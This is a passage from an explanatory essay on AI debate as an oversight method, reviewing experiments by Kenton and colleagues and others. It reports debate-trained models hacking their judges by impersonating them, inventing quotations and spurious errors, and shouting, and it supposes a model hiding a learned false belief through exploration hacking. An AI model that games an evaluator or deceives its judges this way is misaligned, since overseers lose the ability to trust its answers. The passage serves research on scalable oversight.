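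Models may also learn to exploit a judge more easily than they learn mathematics. In the 2026 experiments, a model trained on true answers improved much more on its training problems than on new ones. Gains in reward from the AI judge carried over to new problems more readily, and the contrast was sharper with only a fifth of the training problems. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific, which could let a trick learned on a few problems work on many others.

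To test a judge that was less able to check claims for itself, Kenton and colleagues removed its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. The table shows what the models learned with each judge.

| Judge | Format | What the model learned | How the judge responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Solution only | Impersonating the judge or critic; sounding authoritative | Accepted unjustified claims |
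| Standard | With critique | Solver: shortcuts. Critic: pointing out skipped steps; quibbling over wording | Checked the solution step by step |
| Weakened | Solution only | Impersonation, including remarks such as "The judge is convinced" | Echoed the solver's reasoning |
| Weakened | With critique | Critic: inventing quotations; claiming that the solver had misread the problem | Was easily swayed by the critic |
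| Weakened | With critique and rebuttal | Solver also: accusing the critic, in bold type and capitals | Concentrated on mathematical details |

With the weakened judge, the judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy held up best with a rebuttal and worst with the solution only. The rebuttal brought accuracy almost up to the level reached with the standard judge and a critique, even though the solver used the extra turn partly for shouting. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal made no difference because that judge's performance was already holding up.

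Critics did more harm in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate at mathematics while the critic learned to exploit a weaker judge with spurious objections. The model had largely mastered the problems before training began, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the length of its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues also had trouble with critics until they limited the length of critiques. They think debate training leads to judge hacking by default without such restrictions.

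The solver's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.4. The critic then learns to make such harsh objections that the judge accepts only 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right answers, but they still earn 0.3 more on average than wrong ones, so training still favors them. If the judge rejected everything, right and wrong answers would earn the same reward, and training would no longer favor right ones.

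A critic might also protect a judge without refuting anything. If one program had chosen all six pixels in the 2018 pixel debates, it might have searched through enough combinations to find six that made a 4 look like a 9 to the judge. An opponent that chose three of the pixels would make such combinations hard to assemble, even if its own choices revealed little about the digit. If debate works mainly in this way, it helps a fixed judge with odd weaknesses but might do little for a judge trained on the protocol. Kenton and colleagues never trained their judge, so their results can't show whether the critic helped in this way or by exposing errors.

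The truth would have an advantage if models argued better for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with four models on 145 subjective questions, such as moral dilemmas, on which each model had given consistent answers. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated the ones against the debater's view higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. When the models could choose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they tended to choose the judge's side.

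Sincere arguments were more persuasive, but this supports the premise only weakly, because a model can argue sincerely for something false and the experiment involved no training. Training a model to win would strengthen its incentive to side with the judge.

### The case for juries

As Carro and colleagues report, Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. They argued that a diverse jury could reduce this risk, because different judges might not share the weaknesses that debaters can learn in a single judge.

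Suppose each of three judges accepts a misleading argument 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will accept it about 10% of the time. If they all make the same errors, a majority vote does no better than one judge. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from the same model, which could reduce random errors but not systematic ones.

Finding judges with different weaknesses is difficult. *SLMJury* (2026) had five small models judge whether answers were correct, and tested all ten possible three-member juries. The best jury was 89.61% accurate, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Choosing models with different errors might help more, but developers would need to know which cases each model gets wrong, and they don't have that information when the models are in use. In the jury experiments of Carro and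 colleagues described earlier, discussion helped seven-judge panels only when they mixed different models and personas.

These accuracy figures also come from debaters that had not been trained to fool a jury. A trained debater would look for arguments that fool two judges out of three, and might find some even if they are rare among ordinary arguments. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments measure average performance, whereas Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial. None of the training runs described here used a mixed jury, so it is unknown whether one would prevent judge hacking or only delay it.

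### Whether the two sides stay opposed

Kenton and colleagues' training runs are good evidence that rewards can make two copies of one model oppose each other. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even though it was instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. A critic instructed to attack the solution ended up behaving the same way. When the researchers paired solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training, they found no sign of the repeated loss and recovery of skills that Irving and colleagues had feared.

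Training the critic alongside the solver seems to matter. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than training on the solution alone. The same was true when debates could end in a draw.

The rewards also overcame instructions to deceive. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first, though sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training, it ignored the instruction and solved problems normally. This also happened without a critic, so the judge's rewards must have been enough to cause it.

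With the weakened judge, however, a critic instructed to mislead invented errors throughout training, and the judge believed them. Because these false claims won, training gave the critic no incentive to stop. The two sides stayed opposed, as the premise requires, but only the solver became more honest. It still became about as accurate as it did against an ordinary critic.

Ignoring an instruction is also easier than giving up a goal. Suppose a model had learned the goal of spreading a certain false belief. Since the same model plays both parts, it could defend the belief as solver and not mention the flaw as critic. The critic would lose reward by leaving the flaw out, and training should correct this if the critic ever raises the objection. If it never does, training cannot reinforce the objection, which is the problem of exploration hacking again. Kenton and colleagues leave tests of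 learned deception to future work.

Lechner and colleagues suggest developing training methods in which debaters cooperate, because in their work cooperating debaters sometimes learned when opposing debaters did not. But those cooperating debaters shared the aim of finding the truth. Irving and colleagues warned that two models rewarded for agreeing might agree on a lie.

### Whether honesty carries over to use

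People would mostly use a debate-trained model without staging a debate. Kenton and colleagues came close to testing this by measuring the accuracy of the solver's first answer, written before any critique, on problems outside the training set. So some of the benefit carried over from debating to answering. But the new problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the solver's prompt warned that an opponent would scrutinise its work. They don't report results without that warning, or on other kinds of task.

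Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for debate. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk when a question involves values or has no clear answer. Even in mathematics, they checked only the final answer, which a solver can get right through faulty reasoning.

Under UK AISI's safety case, developers would keep running debates about the agent's actions while it was in use and regularly retrain it on the results, so the case doesn't rely on honesty carrying over from training. A model that behaved well only when it expected training would have no period in which to behave differently. The finished paper would also have to pass several separate debates. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a false claim, three debates would all miss it once in 1,000 times. But if the judge consistently misunderstood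 that kind of claim, the paper would pass all three. Debates about whether a paper contains false statements could also miss a paper that misleads through its choice of true statements.

Continued training corrects an error only after the agent has made it, so it is adequate only where a few errors can't do great harm. UK AISI concedes that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet this condition. Developers of those systems would need evidence in advance that the model will stay honest in situations unlike its training, and so far UK AISI has only early ideas about how to get that evidence.
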